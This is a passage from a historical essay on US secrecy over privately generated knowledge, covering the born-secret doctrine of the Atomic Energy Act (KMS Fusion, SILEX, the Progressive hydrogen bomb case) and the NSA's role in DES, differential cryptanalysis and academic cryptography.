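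- The instruction to control Restricted Data was a statement of policy and did not grant a power.
- The rules on security clearances concerned contractors and licensees, which suggested that the AEC had no control over anyone else.
- The power to issue regulations protecting Restricted Data covered only data that a person received through activities authorized under the Act.

Barrett also thought that Congress would have mentioned such a drastic step if it had intended one. Franklin Parks, the AEC's lawyer on the subject, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when the public and Congress wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb. Justice Department officials eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the AEC remove its specific references to criminal penalties.

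When the AEC published its proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data, because significant private research began only after 1954. The AEC revised the text and again had doubts about the law. It deferred the regulation, Part 26, for the last time in January 1969 and never issued it.

The government relied on diplomacy abroad. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how American officials sought a common classification policy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The four countries have had such an understanding since 1960, but it did not prevent A. Q. Khan, who later worked on Pakistan's bomb, from stealing the technology. The technology then spread to Iran and North Korea.

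### KMS Fusion

KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, approached the AEC in late 1969 about its work on controlled fusion. Its scientists planned to fire short, powerful laser pulses at fuel pellets to make their atoms fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also depends on fusion, and the AEC thought the research could be useful in weapon design. The AEC had again found a private company producing information that it considered born classified.

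Without Part 26, the AEC returned to an older method, the no-fund contract. Under such a contract, the government pays nothing and the company agrees to follow its security rules. Two years earlier, when the staff considered making these contracts compulsory, the AEC's general counsel had objected that a regulation forcing private people to sign one would be "very unorthodox". KMS signed one, so the AEC never had to find out whether it could control the research without a contract.

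The doctrine delayed a private patent application by Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS. He applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for fusion. The application contained Restricted Data, and a secrecy order followed that October. The order lasted four years, until the AEC released the information under a new classification guide. The patent office then refused the patent because the Act forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Brueckner appealed, and the Energy Department supported him. In June 1980, almost ten years after he filed, an appeals court ruled for him because the pellets also had peaceful uses.

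The AEC also tried to find private work before it spread. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the agency once a process had been demonstrated, so that it could give "appropriate classification and reporting guidance". Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Andrew Weston-Dawkes, a later classification director at the Energy Department, as saying that officials had long approached people in the private sector in this way.

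### SILEX

The best-documented case concerns SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it.

By then the Energy Department had put some limits on its own doctrine. Public interest groups had objected to the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and the department responded with a regulation in 1998. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the regulation allowed only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify private information. The decision had to be in writing, and the department had to announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette.

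The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), published on 26 June, takes up less than a page. It states that the Secretary of Energy has classified information about "certain elements" of the process but does not name the elements or describe the harm from disclosing them. An official told Secrecy News that the decision came from a "non-adversarial" process and that the owners would not contest it.

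It is a little odd to classify information that the doctrine already treats as secret. The 1998 regulation is probably best read as a promise about enforcement. The government still claims that the statute covers private work, but a senior official now has to say so publicly before the department acts on that claim. This makes Restricted Data from private sources look a little more like ordinary classified information.

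Classification did not stop the technology from advancing. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists and other arms control groups opposed it because they feared that laser enrichment would help nuclear weapons spread. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* still describes laser separation as commercially unproven.

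Secrecy News at first called SILEX the only private invention that the government had classified under the Act, then published a correction. Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser process, and a former classification director recalled KMS as another. There may be others, since the government did not have to announce such decisions before 1998.

In these cases the government mostly secured secrecy by agreement. KMS accepted a contract, and the owners of SILEX did not object. A company that hopes to sell enrichment or fusion technology has good reasons to cooperate with the agency that regulates it, and it often wants to keep its methods from competitors. Someone who wanted to publish would have more reason to challenge the doctrine.

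### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, set out in 1978 to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He had taken a few undergraduate science courses and held no security clearance. He read encyclopedias and other published material, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and interviewed scientists and officials, usually telling them who he was and what he was writing. He then pieced together a description of the bomb's basic design.

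Morland was writing for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and its editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security and hindered debate about nuclear weapons. On 27 February 1979 the Energy Department received a copy of his article with a request to check its technical accuracy. Reviewers found Restricted Data in it. The department offered to help rewrite the sensitive parts so that the rest could appear, but the magazine decided to publish the whole article. On 9 March the government obtained a temporary court order against publication.

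The government argued that Morland had reason to believe his article would help foreign nations, that publishing it would therefore be a crime under the Act, and that the Act allowed an injunction to prevent that crime. It never claimed that he had stolen anything or seen a classified document. It conceded that some of the information was public, but said that no publication had brought so much of it together or correctly described the design of American weapons. It also claimed the power to censor information "originating in the public domain" if putting the pieces together created an immediate and irreparable danger. In a brief, it added that even Morland's "original work product" would be Restricted Data.

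The magazine answered that a diligent reader could find everything in the article in public sources. It relied on *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which the government charged a man with espionage for sending Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, catalogues, conversations and other sources open to anyone, and the appeals court held that this was not espionage. The magazine also argued that the Act was too broad, because it banned all communication on its subjects regardless of source, and too vague, because no citizen could tell which information the government had released.

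### Judge Warren's decision

Judge Robert Warren heard the case in closed session on 23 March and issued a preliminary injunction three days later. He thought Morland's article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, since it could provide "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." He did not consider it a "do-it-yourself" guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industrial base and a group of gifted scientists. After reading technical statements from both sides, he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed those details to debate nuclear policy.

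He then weighed the risk of wrongly ruling against the magazine, which would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, against the risk of wrongly ruling against the government, which might lead to thermonuclear annihilation and make the right to publish moot. He thought most judges facing that choice would protect life first. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, an exception recognized in *Near v. Minnesota*, and found that it met Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case.

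This comparison considers how bad each mistake would be but largely leaves out how likely it is. Nuclear war is so terrible that, by this reasoning, even a tiny chance of contributing to it would justify suppressing almost any article. Stewart had asked whether disclosure would "surely" cause direct and immediate damage. Warren found only that the article "could possibly" help some country, which would still have had to build a fission bomb, acquire the industry to make a hydrogen bomb, and decide to use one. His argument is a reasonable way to decide about catastrophic risks, but it does not seem to satisfy Stewart's test.

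His answer to the Pentagon Papers comparison was stronger. He thought those documents were more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger the country, and in this case Congress had authorized an injunction.

The lawsuit also helped expose the secret it was meant to protect. The Energy Department's rules normally forbade weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of published bomb designs. To get an injunction, however, the government had to persuade a judge that Morland was right. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown stated under oath that the article correctly described the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon, and the government filed his statement publicly. Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn that releasing such statements was itself a serious breach of security. The government then classified their letter for almost a year,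 although a national publication had already printed it. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is a book-length account of the case from Argonne.

### The Hansen letter and the abandoned appeal

The magazine appealed and asked for a faster hearing. The appeals court refused, and in July the Supreme Court declined to order one because the defendants had caused delays. The injunction remained in force through the summer.

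Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who was also working on the subject, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers on 27 August. It contained much the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The Energy Department tried to warn every recipient that the letter was classified, and on 15 September the government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter. The government had not known that the paper had a copy.

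On 17 September, four days after the appeals court heard argument, the government announced that it would stop trying to restrain publication. It asked the courts to end both cases because the information was already public. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records the dismissal on 1 October without any ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

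The parties reached a final settlement in September 1980. Warren released about 95 percent of the secret court papers and said the government would not prosecute anyone over the affair. He refused to remove his orders from the record or to award the magazine its legal expenses of about $250,000.

The case therefore decided little. One trial judge found the government's showing strong enough to block one article until a full trial, which never took place. He rejected the claim that the Act was too vague or too broad, but did not discuss the born-secret doctrine by name. No appellate court has ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional or whether the Act covers a private person's own ideas. Secrecy News points out that Morland had worked out information the government already had and had classified, so the facts were not quite those of a born secret. A court could uphold an injunction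 in that situation and still reject one against the inventor of something new.

The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress in 1980 that the Act had "served as an effective legal mechanism", because two judges had issued orders. Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the information had come out anyway. He asked Fygi whether the department's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. "That may very well be true", Fygi replied. If so, the government had a reason to leave the law untested, since an unfavorable ruling would have ended the threat.

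### The case for the doctrine and the case against it

The best argument for born secrecy is that publishing a weapon design is irreversible. A court can at least partly compensate someone whose article it wrongly delayed, but nobody can take back a design after a foreign government has copied it, so punishing the publisher may come too late. Ordinary classification also requires an official to know the information exists, and a private discovery might be published before any official hears of it. In its brief against *The Progressive*, the government defended the doctrine on this ground, as a way to hold information back until experts had assessed it. In 1980 the Energy Department argued that the danger had grown since the 1940s, because more countries, and perhaps terrorists, might now try to build a bomb.

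Supporters can add that the category is narrow. It concerns one technology, and few private people need to discuss the inner workings of a bomb. The government has also released a great deal of information, first on basic science and later on much of the technology of nuclear power.

The statute's wording is broader, however. In a 1980 article that the House committee reprinted, the law professor Mary Cheh pointed out that "all data" about the use of nuclear material for energy could include evidence that reactors were unsafe or that their workers had higher rates of cancer. The government has not used the Act that way and might well lose in court if it tried, but critics object that a citizen's freedom to publish then depends on the government's restraint. That freedom also depended on what the AEC chose to declassify. In 1948 the AEC opened most of physics and biology to unclassified work,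 but the remaining limits prevented researchers from working openly on uranium or plutonium. In 1957 the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress that outsiders dared not publish an original thought on reactors because only the declassification officials knew for certain what had been released.

Kenyon's complaint leads to the best argument against the doctrine, which is that people are not told when it forbids them to share their own ideas. Someone who signs a contract or holds a clearance has agreed to keep secrets, which are usually marked, but a student who works out a design from textbooks has made no such agreement and sees no warning. The government cannot publish a full list of what remains secret, because the list would reveal too much. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that it was "intolerable in a free society" for the government to declare that an idea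 he had disclosed to a friend had always been restricted.

The criminal law weakens this objection a little. Prosecutors must show that the defendant at least had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States or help another country, so someone unaware of the danger should be safe from prison. Cheh thought this test too easy to meet, because a foreign country gains some advantage just by learning what Americans know. And an author who asks the Energy Department for advice may be sued, as *The Progressive* was less than two weeks after the department received its article.

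Several critics proposed narrowing the doctrine. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, urged Congress to make atomic data "born free" except for weapons data and anything else that officials specifically found dangerous. A panel reporting to Congress in 1956 also wanted to limit the doctrine to weapons. The AEC opposed this, partly because it would have lost most of its exclusive power to decide what atomic information stayed secret. Congress never adopted the change.

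The narrower version seems much easier to defend. A detailed weapon design has few peaceful uses and could do enormous harm, while reactor research has obvious public value and other countries were already publishing it by the 1950s. Enrichment is hard to classify because the same machine makes fuel for power stations and material for bombs. A rule limited to weapons would leave private enrichment research outside the doctrine, even though officials most wanted to control private work in the cases of centrifuges and SILEX. The narrower rule would also have made little difference to Morland, whose article was about a weapon. The government could not keep the subject secret even while an injunction against him was in force, because another amateur had reached much the same answer and mailed it to several newspapers.

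## The NSA, the Data Encryption Standard and differential cryptanalysis

A request to one company kept a discovery about codebreaking out of print for 16 years, far longer than the six months or so that a court order held back *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article. By 1974 a team at IBM knew a powerful way to attack ciphers. The team strengthened its own cipher against the attack and, after talks with the NSA, published nothing about it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a United States federal standard from 1977, and for years outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, gave IBM's account of the design and of the decision not to publish the attack.

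### From Lucifer to a federal standard

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of binary digits (bits) that the sender and receiver share. Until about 1970 the NSA had a near-monopoly on serious work on ciphers in the United States. IBM entered the field because of demand from banks. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked the company to protect the messages that the bank's cash dispensers exchanged with a central computer. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a family of ciphers called Lucifer, and the company formed a group under Walter Tuchman to turn it into a product.

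The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian agency that set computer standards for the government, wanted one cipher for all unclassified federal data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes the search. The NBS published a call for ciphers in May 1973 and received few replies. It tried again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a descendant of Lucifer. The NBS had little cryptographic expertise, so it asked the NSA to help judge the entries, and the two agencies chose IBM's.

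The NSA had already helped to shape that entry. Thomas R. Johnson, an NSA historian, described the episode in an internal history, which the National Security Archive (2008) published with many passages blacked out. After the disappointing first call, the NSA began work on its own cipher. When one of its senior officials learned what Tuchman was doing, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher jointly.

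Johnson writes that the decision to take part was "hardly unanimous" inside the NSA, since a good public cipher would help foreigners as well as Americans. Those in favor argued that in the long run protecting one's own communications mattered more than reading an enemy's. Once they had won, the agency tried to limit the damage. A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers, leaving the NSA fewer to worry about. According to Johnson, the NSA also helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, and it pressed for a shorter key. IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56.

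### The suspicions

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, thought the key was too short. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every key until one produces a readable message. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 million billion. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) summarizes Diffie and Hellman's estimate of the cost of such a search. A chip could test one key every microsecond, so a machine with a million chips could test them all in about a day. Each key it found would cost about $5,000, and the machine itself would cost $20 million to build, which was too much for a criminal but easily affordable for the NSA.

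The NBS replied that the search would take 17,000 years on its existing machines, but the claim was about a machine built for the purpose. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought such a machine would cost $10 to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

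The other complaint concerned the S-boxes, eight fixed tables at the core of the cipher that replace one group of bits with another. IBM published the tables but did not explain how it had chosen them. The designer of such a table can in principle build in a hidden regularity, a "trapdoor", that makes the cipher easy to break for anyone who knows about it. The tables were plainly not random, and the NBS record of a second workshop lists their "non-random structure" and the length of the key among the potential weaknesses. Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues had tried to break DES in 1976 and worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables alone, but could not tell what the rules were for.

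At the second workshop, IBM explained why it would not share all the rules. The NSA had found sensitive information while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it in public. So the critics knew that the tables involved a secret, but not whether it was a weakness or a defense.

The Senate committee investigated in 1977 and published its summary in April 1978. It found that the NSA had "convinced" IBM that a smaller key was enough, had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and had certified that the cipher had no mathematical weakness it knew of. The committee also found that the agency "did not tamper with the design" and that IBM had made all the decisions itself. These findings are barely compatible. IBM could have chosen the key length itself, but it did so after being told which length was enough by the country's leading codebreakers, who were also helping to choose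 the standard. The full study stayed classified, so critics could not check the summary, which did not name the attack that explained the S-boxes.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits. It splits each block into two halves of 32 bits and puts them through 16 rounds. Each round has the same steps:

1. The cipher takes the right half and repeats some of its bits, which makes 48.
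2. It combines these with 48 bits drawn from the key, using XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ.
3. It feeds the result to the eight S-boxes. Each takes six bits and looks up four bits to replace them.
4. It shuffles the resulting 32 bits in a fixed way and XORs them into the left half. Then the halves change places.

An attacker who tries to follow a message through these steps gets stuck at the second, because the key bits are unknown. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once and looking only at the difference between them, meaning the XOR of the two. If both messages meet the same key bits *k*, the key cancels out:

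(*x* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*y* ⊕ *k*) = *x* ⊕ *y*

Repeating and shuffling the bits also changes the difference in a completely predictable way. Only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty, and an attacker can calculate how much because their tables are public.

Take the first S-box, S1, and pairs of inputs that differ by 110100. S1 has 64 possible inputs, and each has exactly one partner at that difference, so there are 64 pairs if the order counts. The inputs 000100 and 110000 are one such pair. S1 turns them into 1101 and 1111, which differ by 0010. Doing the same for all 64 pairs gives the counts in Biham and Shamir's table:

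| Difference between the outputs | Pairs out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0001 | 8 |
| 0010 | 16 |
| 0011 | 6 |
| 0100 | 2 |
| 0111 | 12 |
| 1000 | 6 |
| 1101 | 8 |
| 1111 | 6 |
| each of the other eight | 0 |

An attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time, and half of the 16 possible differences never appear. If S1 spread the differences evenly, each would appear four times.

An attacker can use the same counts to find key bits. Suppose the attacker knows that two six-bit groups were 000001 and 110101 before they were combined with the key and entered S1, and that the outputs of S1 differed by 1101. With this input difference, only eight inputs to S1 can produce that output difference, so only eight of the 64 possible values for these six key bits remain. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, with an output difference of 0011, alone leaves six values. Only 010111 and 100011 are consistent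 with both pairs. The attacker can then use a pair with a different input difference to decide between those two.

In the last round, the attacker can read the inputs off the encrypted messages but cannot see the difference that the S-boxes produced. To work that out, the attacker must know how the two messages differed shortly before the end, which means predicting a difference through almost the whole cipher.

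### Why the attack needs 2^47 messages

The prediction is a chain of likely differences, one for each round, and its probability is roughly the product of the probabilities for each round. Even with odds of one in four at a single S-box, most chains soon become too unlikely to be useful.

The best chain that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds. It starts with two messages whose right halves are identical and whose left halves differ in a fixed pattern. In the first round the S-boxes receive identical inputs and must give identical outputs, so the pattern survives with certainty. The halves then change places and the pattern enters S1, S2 and S3. The attacker now needs all three boxes to give the same output for both messages although their inputs differ. This happens in 14 of 64 pairs for S1, 8 of 64 for S2 and 10 of 64 for S3:

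14/64 × 8/64 × 10/64 ≈ 1/234

When it does happen, the difference after two rounds is the same as at the start, so the same two steps can be repeated. Thirteen rounds contain six of these unlikely steps and seven that are certain, so all thirteen hold with probability (1/234)^6, or about 2^-47.2, which is roughly one pair in 160 trillion.

A chain of 13 rounds was enough to attack a version of DES with 15 rounds. Lengthening the chain, the obvious way to attack the full 16 rounds, adds another unlikely step and lowers the probability to 2^-55.1. The attack would then be no better than trying keys, which takes 2^55 attempts because a symmetry in DES halves the search.

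Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, put the extra round at the beginning, where it does not lower the probability. The attacker lets the pattern enter S1, S2 and S3 in the first round and accepts whatever difference comes out. Those boxes produce only 12 bits in total, so there are 2^12 possible differences. The attacker prepares a batch of 2^13 messages whose left halves cover all of these differences. A batch contains 2^24 useful pairs, and in exactly 2^12 of them the difference in the left halves cancels the output of the first round. Those pairs enter the second round with exactly the difference that the chain requires.

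A batch contains a pair that follows the entire chain with probability 2^12 × 2^-47.2 = 2^-35.2. The attacker therefore needs about 2^35.2 batches of 2^13 messages, or 2^48.2 messages in total. Adding a second, equally likely pattern gives four times as many pairs from twice as many messages. This halves the number of messages needed to 2^47.2, which Biham and Shamir round to 2^47. The attacker can immediately discard more than 99.9 percent of the encrypted messages, because their differences show that they did not follow the chain. Analyzing the rest takes about as much work as 2^37 encryptions.

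These figures make the attack sound more practical than it is. The attacker has to choose the messages and get someone who holds the secret key to encrypt them. Coppersmith puts the total at more than 10^15 bytes, which would take a device encrypting a megabyte a second over 35 years to process. Trying keys needs many more operations, but the attacker can do them all on his own machine. Coppersmith therefore objects to comparing the two numbers directly.

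### Rediscovery and Coppersmith's explanation

Several outsiders were working towards the idea at about the same time. In 1988 Bert den Boer used part of it to break the original four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. That year two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, began to develop the general method. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a conference in 1989 without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack that broke four-round FEAL with only 20 chosen messages. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), a report dated 19 July, applied it to DES with up to 15 rounds.

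DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Differential cryptanalysis broke a later, eight-round version of FEAL with about 128 chosen messages, and an eight-round version of Lucifer, the ancestor of DES, with 24 pairs. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to DES made it weaker. Putting the same eight S-boxes in a different order could reduce the number of messages needed from 2^47 to about 2^38, and random S-boxes made the cipher very easy to break. So it was hard to believe that IBM had arrived at this arrangement by luck.

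Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, told them that the team had designed the S-boxes and the shuffling step to defeat their method, which it called the "T attack". His 1994 paper lists the design rules. Under one rule, no input difference may lead to the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, counted without regard to order. The 16 out of 64 in the table above is at that limit. Another rule keeps the three-box pattern that Biham and Shamir later used as improbable as the team could manage.

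He also explained why IBM had published none of this. Publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its lead over other countries in cryptography. He attributed the secrecy to "the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses." He mentioned discussions with the NSA before the decision not to publish, but did not say who made that decision.

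Because differential cryptanalysis was kept secret, FEAL's designers and others who published ciphers in the 1980s built them without a defense that IBM had known about since 1974. People who relied on those ciphers were vulnerable to any agency that knew the attack. That vulnerability was presumably part of the attack's value to the NSA, but it affected American companies that bought the ciphers as much as it did foreign ministries.

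### Stronger tables and a shorter key

The evidence that the NSA secretly improved DES is weaker than it looks, though many writers concluded from Coppersmith's paper that the agency did so while critics were accusing it of sabotage. Coppersmith credits the defense against differential cryptanalysis to IBM's own team. The Senate committee says the NSA helped only indirectly with the S-boxes, and Johnson's account, which gives the NSA more credit, comes from inside the agency. The NSA fairly clearly let a strong design through when it didn't have to, but how much of that strength it contributed is uncertain.

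The NSA seems to have trusted DES. It recommended the cipher to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds, and its director later approved it for some classified traffic. In decades of public research, no one has found a trapdoor.

The evidence on key length is much less favorable to the NSA. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every possible key in a little over nine days. A full search would have taken six and a half years with the 64-bit key that IBM had wanted, and 52 minutes with the NSA's 48 bits.

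There is a technical case for the shorter key, because a longer one adds little security if a cipher has a shortcut that works regardless of key length. Biham and Shamir showed that even a version of DES with 768 independent key bits could be broken in at most 2^61 steps, so DES with a 128-bit key would have been far less secure than its key length implied. But their attack requires an enormous number of messages encrypted under the victim's key, while an attacker with EFF's machine needed only a sample or two. For a bank or a government office, the real limit on security was therefore the length of the key, which the NSA had argued for making shorter.

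EFF's machine came 21 years after the standard, which is consistent with the view of most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted that DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. But the machine shows only when a small charity could afford the search, and a government could have afforded it much earlier. Diffie and Hellman's basic point was right, although their $20 million estimate may have been too optimistic for 1977.

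The two readings of the NSA's conduct are more compatible than the old argument suggests. If a cipher has a short key and no attack faster than searching the keys, only someone who can build a very large machine can break it. In 1977, only a handful of governments could do that. An agency that both protects and breaks codes might well want such a cipher. This view is supported by Johnson's description, in which the NSA strengthened the cipher against everything but a search of the keys and then tried to shorten the search.

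DES was still vulnerable to linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The attack looks for sums of message bits, encrypted bits and key bits that are even numbers slightly more or less than half the time. Against DES it needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. In 1994 Matsui used it to recover a DES key in 50 days with 12 workstations. IBM had a rule that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith admits that a stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped more, and that, as far as he remembers, IBM did not have one.

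This suggests that IBM's team did not know Matsui's attack. It is weaker evidence about the NSA, which may not have known the attack either, may have known and kept quiet, or may have judged that DES was strong enough anyway. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known, he refused to answer.

### Why IBM agreed

IBM kept the attack secret because the NSA asked it to, not because of any of the powers in the earlier sections. The attack did not involve nuclear technology, so the born-secret rule did not apply, and the record contains no secrecy order or injunction over it. Even so, the company treated its work much as it would have treated a government secret. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, repeats what Tuchman told the journalist Steven Levy about the team's documents. IBM stamped them confidential,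 numbered them and locked them in safes at the NSA's request, because the government considered them classified. Tuchman said, "They said do it. So I did it."

The government probably could not have insisted, given the ownership condition for classification. But Tuchman had accepted a clearance and was working with the NSA, and anything he learned from the agency could be classified under the ordinary rules. After months of joint work, it would have been hard to separate IBM's ideas from the NSA's. IBM apparently never tested whether the government could insist.

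IBM had good reasons to cooperate. It wanted its cipher to become the federal standard, and the NSA, which made the request, was also advising on the choice. Publishing the attack would have earned IBM some scientific credit but no obvious revenue. Coppersmith describes a concern for national security, and there is no reason to doubt that he shared it. The group was also small, as he names ten developers at two sites and several consultants, all of whom answered to IBM. The NSA could not go through a single employer to reach the university researchers it tried to restrain from the late 1970s.

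The request bound only the people who already knew the secret, a weakness that a secrecy order would have shared. Biham and Shamir had made no promise of secrecy. The complete cipher had been in print since the 1970s, so they could study its design even though IBM had withheld the reasons for it.

### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Britain kept a larger discovery, public-key cryptography, secret in the same years, with less success. Older ciphers, including DES, require two parties to share a secret key before they can communicate, and delivering keys safely to thousands of users is expensive. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key by having each user publish one key and keep a matching one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

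In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at Britain's codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed that such a system was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. A user publishes the product of two large prime numbers for others to encrypt with, and keeps the primes for decrypting. This works because multiplying the primes is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

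Outsiders soon rediscovered all of it. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement like Williamson's in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced the RSA cipher, which is very close to Cocks's. GCHQ acknowledged its priority only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. AirVectors' *Modern Cryptology*, an online history of ciphers, calls this the "shadow history" of the subject.

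| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | 16 |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 (Ellis) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 |
| Public-key encryption based on primes | 1973 (Cocks) | 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 4 |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 (Williamson) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 2 |

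The often quoted figure of 18 years for differential cryptanalysis counts from IBM's discovery to Coppersmith's disclosure. The rediscovery came 16 years after IBM's discovery, but the attack may have been secret for longer than that. The NSA recognized at once that it was sensitive, so the agency may have known about it before IBM did. No public record shows when the NSA learned of it.

Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were government employees, and their work was secret under the ordinary rules for officials. IBM's researchers were private employees who agreed to a request for secrecy, and their secret lasted at least ten years longer. The form of secrecy therefore does not seem to explain why one secret outlasted the other. The nature of the problem probably matters more. Anyone who thought about computer networks in the 1970s could see that delivering keys was a nuisance, and Diffie and Hellman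 went looking for a way to avoid it. In 1974, hardly anyone outside government was working on the kind of problem that differential cryptanalysis solves, when almost no modern ciphers were in print to attack. The publication of DES helped change that by giving university researchers a serious cipher to study.

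## The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1989

By 1977 researchers at Stanford, MIT, Wisconsin and elsewhere were publishing on cryptography. The NSA could not deal with them through a single cooperative company, as it had with IBM. Most of the researchers had no security clearance, and they built their careers on publishing.

In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) explains that the government feared academic cryptographers' papers might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, or to notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used. The papers might also help them attack American codes. Code equipment stays in service for decades, so one paper could do damage for a long time. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others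 to last until 2030. But American businesses increasingly needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy about it could also harm national security.

### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 a professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), was preparing a symposium on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. A member named Joseph Meyer wrote to its publications staff, giving only his home address. He said that cryptography came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a government licence to export weapons and technical information about them. He argued that the society was already exporting such information because its journals went abroad, and that many of the papers needed approval before publication. He warned that the society and the authors could face prosecution.

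According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the IEEE official who received the letter passed it on to members without comment. Scholars hurried to get legal advice, and some wondered whether the government might arrest them. Then the journalist Deborah Shapley discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA and reported in *Science* that the agency was harassing researchers.

The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers for them, to make sure the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action against anyone.

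The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, and Thomas Johnson says the same in his internal history for the NSA. But Johnson also writes that the agency was then looking for a way to stop cryptography from going public and was discussing ITAR as one option. Meyer had been pushing that option internally before he wrote the letter. Researchers were therefore wrong to think the agency had sent it, though some NSA officials did want to restrict public cryptography.

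### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

George Davida taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. In October 1977 the university, through an affiliated foundation, applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later he received a secrecy order that barred him from explaining the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The patent office gave him no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

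The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, had paid for part of Davida's research, so one federal agency was trying to suppress work that another had helped support. A reader reports the funding in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), citing what appears to be the resulting patent.

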